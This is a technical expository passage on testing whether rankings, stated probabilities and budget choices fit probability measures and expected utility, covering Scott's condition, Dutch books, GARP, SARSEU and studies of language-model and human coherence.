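Savage's qualitative probability has the same properties. Every probability measure produces a ranking that satisfies all five axioms. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) recounts that de Finetti conjectured the converse, that every ranking satisfying the axioms fits some probability measure. This is true for up to four states, but in 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a counterexample with five.

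Number the states 1 to 5, and suppose an agent ranks {4} below {1,3}, {2,3} below {1,4}, {1,5} below {3,4}, and {1,3,4} below {2,5}. A measure with state probabilities p₁ to p₅ would have to satisfy

$$p_4 < p_1+p_3,$$
$$p_2+p_3 < p_1+p_4,$$
$$p_1+p_5 < p_3+p_4,$$
$$p_1+p_3+p_4 < p_2+p_5.$$

Adding the four inequalities gives 2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ + p₅ on both sides. That sum would have to be smaller than itself, so no measure fits.

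We still have to check that a complete ranking can contain these four comparisons and satisfy de Finetti's axioms. We can build one by starting from a probability measure that gives the five states probabilities of 4/63, 6/63, 13/63, 16/63 and 24/63.

| The agent's lower event | The agent's higher event | Lower event's probability × 63 | Higher event's probability × 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {4} | {1,3} | 16 | 17 |
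| {2,3} | {1,4} | 19 | 20 |
| {1,5} | {3,4} | 28 | 29 |
| {1,3,4} | {2,5} | 33 | 30 |

This measure gives all 32 events different probabilities. It matches the agent's ranking on the first three comparisons but not on the fourth. No event has a probability between 30/63 and 33/63, so {2,5} and {1,3,4} are adjacent in the ranking, and we can swap them without making it intransitive. The swap doesn't violate additivity either, because the two events have no state in common and together cover all five, which leaves no state to add to or remove from both. The new ranking therefore satisfies every axiom on de Finetti's list, and it differs from the measure's ranking in only one of 496 comparisons.

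### Scott's condition

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found a stronger additivity condition that guarantees that a probability measure fits the ranking. In 1964, Dana Scott reproved their result by a method that, according to *Scaled Boolean Algebras*, also applies to other things measured on partially ordered scales.

Scott's condition, known as finite cancellation, compares two equally long lists of events, A₁ to Aₙ and B₁ to Bₙ, which may contain repeats. The lists balance if every state belongs to as many events in the first as in the second. Finite cancellation requires that if the lists balance and Aᵢ ≽ Bᵢ for every i < n, then Bₙ ≽ Aₙ. An agent that satisfies the condition therefore cannot rank every Aᵢ in balanced lists at least as high as Bᵢ and one Aᵢ strictly higher. The four comparisons above violate the condition, because states 1, 3 and 4 occur twice on each side and states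 2 and 5 occur once.

The condition is necessary because balanced lists have equal total probability under any measure. A list's total is the sum of the state probabilities, each multiplied by the number of times that state occurs in the list, and each state occurs equally often in both balanced lists. If every A were at least as probable as its partner and one A were strictly more probable, the first list would have the larger total, which is impossible.

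*Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) notes that Scott used a hyperplane-separation theorem to show that the condition is also sufficient. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the state probabilities. If no probabilities satisfy all the inequalities, the theorem implies that we can multiply some of them by non-negative numbers and add the results to get a contradiction. The coefficients in the inequalities are all −1, 0 or 1, so whole-number multipliers are enough. Multiplying an inequality by three has the same effect as listing that comparison three times. Any contradiction thus corresponds to a pair of balanced lists that finite cancellation forbids, so a ranking that satisfies finite cancellation and de Finetti's other axioms fits some measure.

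Finite cancellation is an infinite family of axioms, because the lists of events can have any length. In *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023) prove that no finite set of axioms can replace it if the axioms use only comparisons between single events. They also give a simple, finite set of axioms for a language that can compare sums of probabilities.

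### A linear program for complete and partial rankings

A tester doesn't need to search through pairs of lists. A linear program, which finds the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints, can look for a measure directly. The unknowns are the state probabilities and a margin t:

$$\text{maximise } t \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(A)-P(B)\ge t \text{ for every recorded } A \succ B,$$

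where A ≻ B means that the agent ranks A strictly higher, P(A) is the sum of the probabilities of the states in A, and the state probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1. If the agent is indifferent between two events, the tester adds the constraint that their probabilities are equal. A measure fits the record if the largest possible t is positive. If t is zero or negative, or if no probabilities satisfy the constraints, no measure fits.

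The program also works for a partial ranking, because the tester includes only the comparisons the agent has made. If a measure fits them, it provides one coherent way to rank the other events.

For the five-state example, the largest possible t is 0. The four differences add up to zero under every measure, so the smallest of them can't be positive. Probabilities of 1/16, 2/16, 3/16, 4/16 and 6/16 reach this maximum by making all four pairs equally probable. Solving the program also gives a multiplier for each constraint, which here is one quarter for each of the four comparisons and zero for the rest. The nonzero multipliers show the tester which four of the 496 comparisons conflict. Reversing any one of the four would remove this particular conflict.

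### How P6 excludes the counterexample

An agent that satisfied all of Savage's postulates could not rank the 32 events in this way, even though the postulates do not include finite cancellation, because Savage's theorem would provide a probability measure that fits all the agent's comparisons. P1 to P5 allow the ranking, so P6 must exclude it. But P6 is partly a structural axiom, and it requires events that were not in the experiment.

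Suppose the tester tosses a coin twice, and the agent treats the four results (HH, HT, TH and TT) as equally likely whichever of the five states occurs. The agent must then rank {4} with HH below {1,3} with HH. Otherwise, adding up the four equally likely quarters of each event would give the wrong order for {4} and {1,3}. The same goes for the other comparisons, so the tester can use a different coin result for each and combine them into two large events:

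- The first event occurs if the state is in {4} with HH, in {2,3} with HT, in {1,5} with TH, or in {1,3,4} with TT.
- The second event occurs if the state is in {1,3} with HH, in {1,4} with HT, in {3,4} with TH, or in {2,5} with TT.

Additivity and transitivity require the agent to rank the first event below the second, since each of the first event's four parts ranks below the corresponding part of the second. But both events contain two quarters each of states 1, 3 and 4, and one quarter each of states 2 and 5. The quarters of a state are equally probable, so the agent should also rank the two events as equal, which contradicts the first ranking. If a tester adds bets that depend on the coin, an agent with the five-state ranking must therefore either violate one of de Finetti's axioms or stop treating the coin as fair.

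*Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) raises the option of requiring that a finite ranking be extendable to an infinite set of states with a richness condition. A finite ranking meets this requirement if and only if some probability measure fits it. The tester can use Scott's condition to check this without offering any extra bets.

### How much a ranking leaves open

Even when a measure fits, it is rarely the only one. Suppose the agent in the rain, cloud and sun example ranks them in that order, from most to least likely. Additivity then settles every other comparison except rain against "cloud or sun". If the agent ranks "cloud or sun" higher, P(rain) must be below 1/2. The measures that fit are the points inside the triangle with corners (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), where the coordinates are the probabilities of rain, cloud and sun. The probability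 of sun can therefore take any value strictly between 0 and 1/3. For example, probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 fit the ranking, and so do 0.49, 0.48 and 0.03.

If rain ranks higher than "cloud or sun", P(rain) could be anywhere between 1/2 and 1. Ibeling and colleagues say that comparisons over a finite space "vastly" underdetermine the probabilities. The single measure that a solver returns is therefore an arbitrary point in a large region. It would be more informative to run the program twice more, maximising and then minimising P(rain), and report the range. Indifference narrows the region more than strict preference does. An agent that is indifferent between betting on rain and on "cloud or sun" must have P(rain) = 1/2, though its probability for sun could still be anything up to 1/4.

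### Numerical reports and guaranteed losses

A language model can also state its probabilities as numbers, which removes most of this ambiguity, although those numbers may not guide the model's actions. Testing the numbers is also stricter than testing only the ranking. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5, any measure with P(rain) above 1/2 fits its ranking of the two events, but no measure fits the numbers, because they add up to 1.1 rather than 1.

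De Finetti's coherence theorem gives the exact test for numerical reports. The test treats each stated probability as the price at which the model will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs. A Dutch book is a set of such trades that loses the model money in every state. The theorem is that stated probabilities for finitely many events fit a probability measure if and only if no Dutch book exists against them.

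Andrews turns this into a linear program for the largest guaranteed profit:

$$L(p)=\max_b\ \min_\omega\ \sum_i b_i\,\bigl(1_i(\omega)-p_i\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i |b_i|\le 1.$$

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, bᵢ is the bettor's stake on that event (negative for a bet against it), and 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event occurs in state ω and 0 otherwise. The bettor picks the stakes, and their score is the bettor's profit in the worst state. The limit on total stakes keeps this profit bounded. L(p) is zero exactly when the reports are coherent.

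In the rain example, the bettor stakes 0.5 against each event, which amounts to selling the model half a ticket on rain for 0.30 and half a ticket on no rain for 0.25. The model pays 0.55 and gets back 0.50 whether or not it rains, so the bettor makes 0.05 per unit staked.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) proves that L(p) is also the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, measured by the largest change in any one probability. In the example, the nearest coherent forecast is 0.55 for rain and 0.45 for no rain, each 0.05 away from the original probability. In a case from the paper's data, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two mutually exclusive ranges of a stock's return, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The combined probability exceeds the sum of the other two by about 0.033, but a bettor has to split the stake three ways to exploit this,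 so the profit is about 0.011 per unit staked.

L(p) depends on which events the tester asks about. Adding events can increase it but never reduce it, so the results of experiments with different events are not directly comparable. L(p) also doesn't measure accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent.

### Coherence checks on language models

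Language models often fail these tests when each question goes to a fresh conversation. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten kinds of check on forecasts by eight models. They counted a violation when the forecasts were at least as inconsistent as probabilities of 0.5 for a statement and 0.6 for its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed on 58% of the statement–negation pairs built from prediction-market questions and on 56% of the pairs in which both questions meant the same thing. It failed only 24% of the checks that compared "A and B" with A and B separately, but these are easier to pass because they accept any probability within a range.

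These checks cover a few related questions at a time. Andrews and Sarkar instead ran the full linear program on 15 models. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and divided the next day's return into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. They asked about each event in a separate session, for 100 combinations of stock and date. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making the Mistral model's forecasts coherent would therefore require changing at least one probability by about 20 percentage points on average. Even the best result is too large to be explained by rounding, since the models gave four decimal places, which could account for a profit of at most 0.00005.

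#### Bias and noise

If a model's answers merely vary at random, averaging repeated answers should make them more coherent. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found a pattern that averaging would not remove. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, half of them about the weather and half about politics. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

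$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B).$$

The sums tended to be further above zero when they had more positive than negative terms, as happens with people. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

One would expect this if the models pull every probability towards 0.5, which is one explanation Zhu and Griffiths consider. Suppose a model reports 0.9p + 0.05 whenever its underlying probability is p. The sum above then comes to 0.05, because the extra 0.05 in one of its two positive terms is not cancelled. Negation checks would not detect this bias, since the model's reports for an event and its negation still add up to 1.

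*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) separates noise from persistent incoherence by asking some questions in three wordings. It tests whether a model's probability estimates obey the law of total probability. For example, a model sees a news source's track record and estimates the probability that the source's latest claim is true. In separate calls, it estimates the probability that the source is careful, the probability that the claim is true if the source is careful, and the probability that the claim is true if the source is careless. The direct estimate should equal the average of the two conditional estimates, weighted by the model's probabilities that the source is careful or careless.

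The two routes differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, the two most coherent of the seven models. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average gap of 0.26 in log-odds, or roughly 6 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. When the wording changed, GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, while Gemini's kept the same sign on particular questions, so averaging should help GLM much more than Gemini. Averaging would also do little for GPT-OSS-120B in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, where 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs.

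All seven models were close to fully coherent on Potash's synthetic problems when the prompt stated every probability, because the task was then a calculation. The models were less coherent when they had to turn verbal evidence into numbers or work through several linked claims.

#### Separate conversations and shared ones

Models are far more coherent when they answer related questions together. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on 30 sets of related forecasting questions. When they asked the questions in separate chats, more than 50% of answers were incoherent for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When they asked them in a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma-4-31B was incoherent on only one set. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one query, its incoherence shrank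 to about what rounding would produce.

Filbry and colleagues take this to mean that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no persistent representation to draw on across chats. In a shared conversation, a model can see the numbers it has already given and choose the next one to match. If it has said 0.6 for rain, it can subtract to get 0.4 for no rain. Passing the test this way therefore doesn't show that the model had a coherent set of beliefs before the conversation began. For users who ask one question at a time, the results from separate chats are more relevant.

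Irrelevant details can also affect the answers. GPT-OSS-120B became significantly less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar added a note that the requester's phone battery was at 70%. The effect was larger when the note instead expressed optimism about the stock or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. An optimistic note might justify a higher probability that the stock will rise, but not probabilities that contradict each other.

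#### Coherence and accuracy

More coherent models also tend to forecast better. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rank correlation between incoherence and forecasting error was 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 for one check on conditional probabilities with prediction-market questions, and 0.71 with questions based on news articles. For the negation check, however, the correlation was 0.60 on the prediction-market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. They also point out that better models may just be better at both forecasting and staying coherent.

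Their attempt to improve forecasts by making them consistent supports this caution. They adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to remove violations of particular checks. The adjusted forecasts did better on those checks, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. A forecaster could satisfy several of the checks by answering 50% to everything.

#### Coherence over time

The tests so far compare probabilities for different events. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a model's probabilities for the same question drift as it produces more answers. A coherent forecaster's probabilities can change with new evidence, but the martingale property requires its expected next probability to equal its current one. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6, and would move to 0.7 after producing A and to 0.5 after producing anything else.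 Its expected next probability is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62, which violates the property. If it would move to 0.45 instead of 0.5, the expected value would be 0.6, which satisfies it.

Kim and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times, keeping the earlier answers in context. They computed each option's probability from the models' outputs rather than asking the models for numbers. On a question from CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with a few answers from independent queries reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the models to make their early predictions match their later ones.

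Stable probabilities were not necessarily better, though. Llama got 50% of CommonsenseQA questions right when Kim and colleagues took its answers from the long sequences without any starting answers, compared with 78% when they asked each question once in the ordinary way.

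## Exact tests from choices under budgets

An agent with coherent probabilities can still make choices that no utility function explains. Economists test for this by giving an agent a budget to divide between goods and repeating the task at different prices. Each choice gives more information than a choice between two bets, because an agent that buys one bundle passes over every other bundle it could have afforded.

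The goods can be claims on the weather. A rain claim pays 1 dollar if it rains tomorrow, and a dry claim pays 1 dollar if it does not. Ten rain claims and two dry claims, written (10, 2), are then an act in Savage's sense, which pays 10 dollars in rain and 2 dollars otherwise. Suppose an agent makes these two purchases with tokens that have no other use:

| Purchase | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Bundle bought | Tokens spent |
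|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | (10, 2) | 22 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | (3, 3) | 6 |

### Afriat's theorem and GARP

If an agent buys x when y costs no more, the purchase reveals a preference for x over y. The preference is strict if y costs less, because the agent could have bought y and spent the difference on something extra. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids cycles of revealed preferences in which at least one preference is strict. An experimenter can check it in four steps:

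1. Compute what each purchased bundle would have cost at the prices of every other purchase.
2. Record a revealed preference wherever the agent could have afforded the other bundle.
3. Add the preferences that follow by transitivity.
4. Look for a bundle x that is revealed preferred to y, even though the agent bought y when x was strictly cheaper.

In the example, (3, 3) would have cost 9 tokens at the first prices. The agent spent 22 on (10, 2), so it strictly prefers (10, 2) to (3, 3). At the second prices, (10, 2) would have cost 12 tokens and the agent spent only 6 on (3, 3), so this purchase doesn't reveal a preference between the two bundles. The revealed preferences contain no cycle, so the choices satisfy GARP.

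Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is the only restriction that utility maximisation places on such a record. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states, as Afriat's theorem, that a record satisfies GARP if and only if some locally non-satiated preference ordering explains every purchase. Locally non-satiated means every bundle has a better one nearby. Without this condition, indifference between all bundles would explain any record.

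The proof also constructs a utility function. For each purchase t, it finds a utility level $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$, the value of an extra token, such that

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x_s-x_t)\quad\text{for all purchases } s \text{ and } t,$$

where $p_t\cdot x$ is the cost of bundle x at the prices of purchase t. The function $U(x)=\min_t\,[u_t+\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x-x_t)]$ then explains the whole record. In the example, we can use utility levels of 13 and 0 and token values of 1 and 3. For r rain claims and d dry claims, this gives

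$$U(r,d)=\min(2r+d-9,\;3r+3d-18).$$

With 22 tokens at the first prices, 2r + d is at most 22, so U is at most 13, and (10, 2) attains this maximum. With 6 tokens at the second prices, U is at most 0, and (3, 3) attains this maximum.

Functions built in this way are always continuous, strictly increasing and concave. So if any locally non-satiated ordering fits a record of purchases, a concave utility function fits it too, and no finite record can contradict concavity alone. As with Wakker's structural axioms, concavity becomes testable when a tester combines it with further requirements.

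### The critical cost efficiency index

Long records usually contain some violation of GARP, so experimenters also measure how serious the violations are. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) does this by shrinking the budgets. For a number e between 0 and 1, the experimenter counts a bundle as affordable only if it cost at most e times what the agent spent. The CCEI is the supremum of the values of e at which no violation remains.

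Suppose an agent buys (6, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (3, 6) at prices (1, 2). In the first purchase it spent 16 tokens when (3, 6) would have cost 12. In the second it spent 15 when (6, 4) would have cost 14. Each bundle is therefore revealed strictly preferred to the other, which violates GARP. The violation disappears once e falls below 14/15, because the second purchase then no longer reveals a preference for (3, 6) over (6, 4). The CCEI is therefore about 0.93, which is usually read to mean that the agent wasted up to 7% of its budget through inconsistency.

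The CCEI can miss a violation that depends on an exact tie. If an agent buys (4, 2) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), GARP fails. But the second bundle would have cost exactly the 6 tokens that the agent spent on the first, so shrinking the budgets by any amount makes it unaffordable in the first choice and removes the violation. The CCEI is therefore 1. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if the tester draws prices independently from continuous distributions, the agent spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on the current prices and income. Whole-number prices violate the first condition, and a language model that can see its earlier answers may violate the last.

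Money pump indices avoid the problem with ties. They measure how much money a trader could extract by exploiting the agent's inconsistent preferences, and they are positive exactly when GARP fails. However, they can jump after a tiny change in a purchase, so they are less convenient as training signals.

### The test for subjective expected utility

The function U above explains the two weather purchases, but it is not an expected utility. *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) gives the exact condition under which purchases fit subjective expected utility (SEU) with a concave utility function. The condition is called the Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility (SARSEU).

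To apply it, take any list of pairs of payoffs from the record, with the larger payoff on the left of each pair. The list may repeat payoffs, but it must balance in two ways. Each state must appear on the left as often as on the right, and so must each purchase. For every pair, divide the price of the claim behind the larger payoff by the price of the claim behind the smaller one. SARSEU requires that the product of these ratios never exceed 1:

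$$\frac{a_1}{b_1}\cdot\frac{a_2}{b_2}\cdots\frac{a_n}{b_n}\le 1,$$

where $a_i$ is the price of the claim behind the larger payoff in the i-th pair, and $b_i$ is the price of the claim behind the smaller one. Echenique and Saito prove that a record satisfies SARSEU if and only if there are a positive probability for every state and a concave, strictly increasing utility function for money such that every purchase maximises expected utility within its budget.

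The weather purchases fail the test on this list:

| Larger payoff | Smaller payoff | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in rain, purchase 1 | 3 in rain, purchase 2 | 2/1 |
| 3 if dry, purchase 2 | 2 if dry, purchase 1 | 1/1 |

Each state and each purchase appears once on each side, so the list balances. The product is 2, so no SEU maximiser with concave utility could have made these purchases.

We can see why from the first-order conditions for an optimum. Let μ be the agent's probabilities and u′ the slope of its utility function. At an optimum, the last token spent on each claim must add the same expected utility, so μ(s)u′(x) = λp for every claim in a purchase, where p is the claim's price and λ is again the value of a token. The rain claims in the two purchases give

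$$\mu(\text{rain})\,u'(10)=2\lambda_1,\qquad \mu(\text{rain})\,u'(3)=\lambda_2,$$

and the dry claims give

$$\mu(\text{dry})\,u'(3)=\lambda_2,\qquad \mu(\text{dry})\,u'(2)=\lambda_1.$$

Dividing within each line removes the probabilities, and multiplying the two results removes the token values:

$$\frac{u'(10)}{u'(3)}\cdot\frac{u'(3)}{u'(2)}=\frac{2\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}\cdot\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}=2.$$

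Hence u′(10) would have to be twice u′(2), which is impossible because the slope of a concave function never increases. The two balance requirements make the unknown probabilities and token values cancel.

Buying equal amounts at equal prices suggests that the agent considers rain and no rain equally likely. If so, it should not buy more of whichever claim is more expensive, but it did in the first purchase. A kink in the utility function at 3 dollars would allow unequal probabilities, but the contradiction would remain because the slope still cannot increase from 2 to 3 to 10 dollars.

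A tester does not have to search through lists of pairs. Taking logarithms turns the first-order conditions into linear equations,

$$\log\mu(s)+v_t(s)=\log\lambda_t+\log p_t(s),$$

where $v_t(s)$ is the logarithm of the slope of utility at the payoff in state s of purchase t. Concavity adds the constraint that $v_t(s)\le v_{t'}(s')$ whenever the first payoff is larger than the second. A linear program can then determine whether any values satisfy all the constraints. If none do, its multipliers identify a list of pairs that violates SARSEU, much as they identify conflicting comparisons in a ranking of events.

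The test is stricter when the agent accepts stated probabilities. Echenique (2019) explains in *New developments in revealed preference theory* that one can then divide each price by the probability of its state and drop the requirement that the states balance. If a prompt puts the chance of rain at 50%, buying (10, 2) at prices (2, 1) is a violation by itself.

#### A graded index

SARSEU either holds or fails, and Andrews adapts the idea behind the CCEI to measure how close a record of choices comes to satisfying it. For a number e between 0 and 1, the test counts a pair only if e times the larger payoff still exceeds the smaller one. Lowering e removes pairs from the test. The index E is the largest e at which the record passes, and it equals 1 exactly when SARSEU holds.

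In the example, 10 and 3 remain a valid pair until e falls to 0.3, but 3 and 2 stop being a valid pair at e = 2/3. No other list violates SARSEU here, so E is 2/3. When a record fails, E always equals the ratio of two payoffs in it, so a computer can find E by binary search over these ratios, solving a linear program at each step.

Andrews compares E with an index that Echenique, Imai and Saito proposed in 2023, which measures how much prices or beliefs would have to change for the record to fit SEU. In the example, the relative price in each purchase would have to shift by a factor of about 1.41, because the two shifts together must cancel a product of 2. If the agent had bought (10, 2.9) instead of (10, 2), E would rise from 0.67 to 0.97, but this factor would stay the same because it depends only on the order of the payoffs.

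### Expected utility without concavity

Assuming concave utility can change the result of a test of expected utility. Suppose the agent gives rain a probability of 3/4. Its utility rises by 1 per dollar up to 3 dollars, by 0.1 per dollar from 3 to 9, by 5.4 between 9 and 10, and by 0.1 per dollar after that. The steep rise just before 10 dollars might reflect a debt of that amount. Buying (10, 2) and then (3, 3) maximises the agent's expected utility on the two budgets, but these purchases violate SARSEU.

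Matthew Polisson, John Quah and Ludovic Renou published a test in 2020 that does not assume concavity. The tester forms a grid from zero and all the payoffs in the record, here 0, 2, 3 and 10 dollars, and looks for increasing utilities at only these four points. Each purchase must be at least as good as every affordable bundle on the grid, and strictly better than any that cost less. They proved that utilities which pass this test on the grid extend to a utility function that explains the purchases on the full budgets.

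Only one comparison matters in the example. The bundle (3, 10) would have cost 16 of the 22 tokens in the first purchase. If π is the probability of rain, the utilities must satisfy

$$\pi\,[u(10)-u(3)]>(1-\pi)\,[u(10)-u(2)].$$

At π = 1/2 this would require u(2) to exceed u(3), so no increasing utility function works. At π = 3/4, utilities of 0, 2, 3 and 9 satisfy it. The constraints are linear only if the tester fixes the probabilities first, because otherwise they multiply unknown probabilities by unknown utilities. A tester who does not know the agent's beliefs must therefore repeat the calculation for many values of π.

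#### Ambiguity-averse agents

The same method can test some models of agents that prefer known odds. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an experiment with three states. As in Ellsberg's urn, subjects know that state 2 has a probability of 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 is split between states 1 and 3.

An Ellsberg pattern can then appear in two purchases. Suppose a subject buys (2, 3, 1) at prices (1, 2, 3), and (1, 3, 2) at prices (3, 2, 1). In the first purchase, swapping the amounts for states 1 and 2 would have saved a token, so the choice makes sense only if state 1 is less likely than state 2. By the same reasoning, the second purchase implies that state 3 is less likely than state 2. But under the stated odds, state 2 has probability 1/3 and the other two states share the remaining 2/3, so they cannot both be less likely than state 2. GARP holds,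 because neither bundle was affordable when the subject bought the other. SARSEU also holds, because it leaves every probability free and the purchases fit an agent that gives state 2 a probability above 1/3. The contradiction therefore depends on the subject believing the stated odds, whereas the contradiction in Ellsberg's original choices did not.

One family of ambiguity models gives extra weight to the worse of the two uncertain payoffs:

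$$U(x)=\tfrac{2}{3}\alpha\,u(\min\{x_1,x_3\})+\tfrac{1}{3}u(x_2)+\tfrac{2}{3}(1-\alpha)\,u(\max\{x_1,x_3\}).$$

At α = 1/2 this is expected utility with equal probabilities, and higher values of α mean more aversion to unknown odds. For any fixed α, the grid test remains a set of linear inequalities. Dembo and colleagues do not test smooth models, the main rival family, because those models' constraints stay nonlinear unless one assumes specific functional forms.

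### How often random choices pass

A passed test is informative only if an agent that does not maximise utility would probably have failed it. In the opening example, no choice of bundles could have violated GARP, because the second budget lies entirely inside the first and no bundle costing 22 tokens at the first prices was affordable in the second purchase. SARSEU has more power on the same budgets, since an agent that picked a random point on each budget line would fail it about one time in five.

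Choices can violate GARP only if budgets cross. Suppose an agent has the same number of tokens at prices (2, 1) and (1, 2). It violates GARP only if, on each budget line, it chooses from the third that lies inside the other budget. A random chooser does this both times with probability 1/9, so it passes 89% of the time. With more budgets, a random chooser is much more likely to fail. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested a language model on 25 random budgets for two goods, and 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

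Beating random choice is easy, however. A model that always puts 50 of its 100 points on each of two assets, whatever the prices, never violates GARP or SARSEU, because its choices are exactly those of an expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility and equal probabilities. Drawing the simulated choices from those of real subjects can make the benchmark harder. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, credit this idea to Andreoni and others. They also derive how many randomly drawn budgets are enough to detect a departure of a given size, provided that the agent's purchases change smoothly with prices and income. They describe their theorems mainly as existence results, because the calculation needs a bound on how sharply purchases can change, which may be hard to determine.

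Using only two goods limits the test in another way. With two goods, every GARP violation includes a pair of purchases that contradict each other directly. The experiment therefore cannot detect an agent whose choices are consistent within every pair but form a cycle across three or more purchases, since this pattern can occur only with three or more goods.

### People's choices under uncertainty

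The experiment that Dembo and colleagues analyse is a strong test by these standards. David Ahn and others published it in 2014. In each of 50 rounds, their 154 subjects divided a budget among claims on the three states by choosing a point on a three-dimensional graph. They were paid for one round picked at random.

Dembo and colleagues compute four scores for each subject. All work like the CCEI, but each places more restrictions on the utility function than the one before. The second and third use stochastic dominance. One bundle dominates another if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching every payoff level and a higher chance of reaching at least one.

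| The utility function must | Subjects scoring exactly 1 | Share scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| be continuous and increasing | 20 | between 75% and 90% |
| also treat states 1 and 3 alike, and respect dominance under the stated odds | 1 | 68.2% |
| also respect dominance with all three states equally likely | 0 | 44.8% |
| also be an expected utility with equal probabilities | 0 | 28.6% |

Few people are perfectly consistent, but most come close to maximising some utility function, and the median CCEI was 0.964. The assumption of equal probabilities does not explain the low scores for expected utility, since using other probabilities for states 1 and 3 did not raise them on average.

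The scores can also show where a subject's choices depart from expected utility. One subject bought nearly equal amounts of the two uncertain claims in almost every round. The subject scored 0.943 for maximising some utility function and 0.928 on the second requirement, but only 0.660 for expected utility. The score was 0.852 under the ambiguity model with the best-fitting α.

For 66 of the 154 subjects (42.9%), this model explained the purchases better than a utility function that respects dominance with equal probabilities. It explained them less well for 69 subjects (44.8%) and equally well for the other 19. The best-fitting α was usually close to 1/2, which indicates only mild ambiguity aversion. The average score fell to between 0.62 and 0.65 when α was near either extreme. In a separate experiment, Echenique, Imai and Saito, in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, also found that most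 subjects' choices fit some utility function but not SEU. Subjects responded to prices in the direction SEU predicts, but not by the predicted amount. Maxmin expected utility, in which the agent considers only the worst probabilities it thinks possible, added no explanatory power.

More flexible models fit any data better, so Dembo and colleagues checked whether their ambiguity result was an artefact. They simulated subjects who chose at random but had the same scores as real subjects on the third requirement. Relaxing that requirement to the second raised the real subjects' scores more than the simulated subjects' scores, as one would expect if many people avoid unknown odds. They also compared the real subjects with 168 people who did the same task knowing that all three states were equally likely. The two groups did not differ significantly in their distributions of scores for utility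 maximisation or for expected utility.

Every subject who violated GARP also made at least one pair of directly contradictory purchases. Dembo and colleagues interpret such pairs as a sign of incomplete preferences, because an agent that cannot compare two bundles might buy either. But a person with complete preferences who sometimes misclicks would also produce such pairs.

### Budget tests on language models

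Chen and colleagues ran the first budget experiment of this kind on a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. The model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of prices. The goods were either two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues ran the experiment 100 times with each pair of goods and gave the same tasks to a sample of people in the United States. The table shows average CCEIs.

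| Task | GPT-3.5, standard wording | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 listed options | People, standard wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 | 0.980 |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.985 |
| Social | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 | 0.967 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 | 0.963 |

With the standard wording, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people, and between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs had no violations. In the risk task, its estimated utility function implies that it spent more than half its points on the cheaper asset, so it was not simply splitting them equally.

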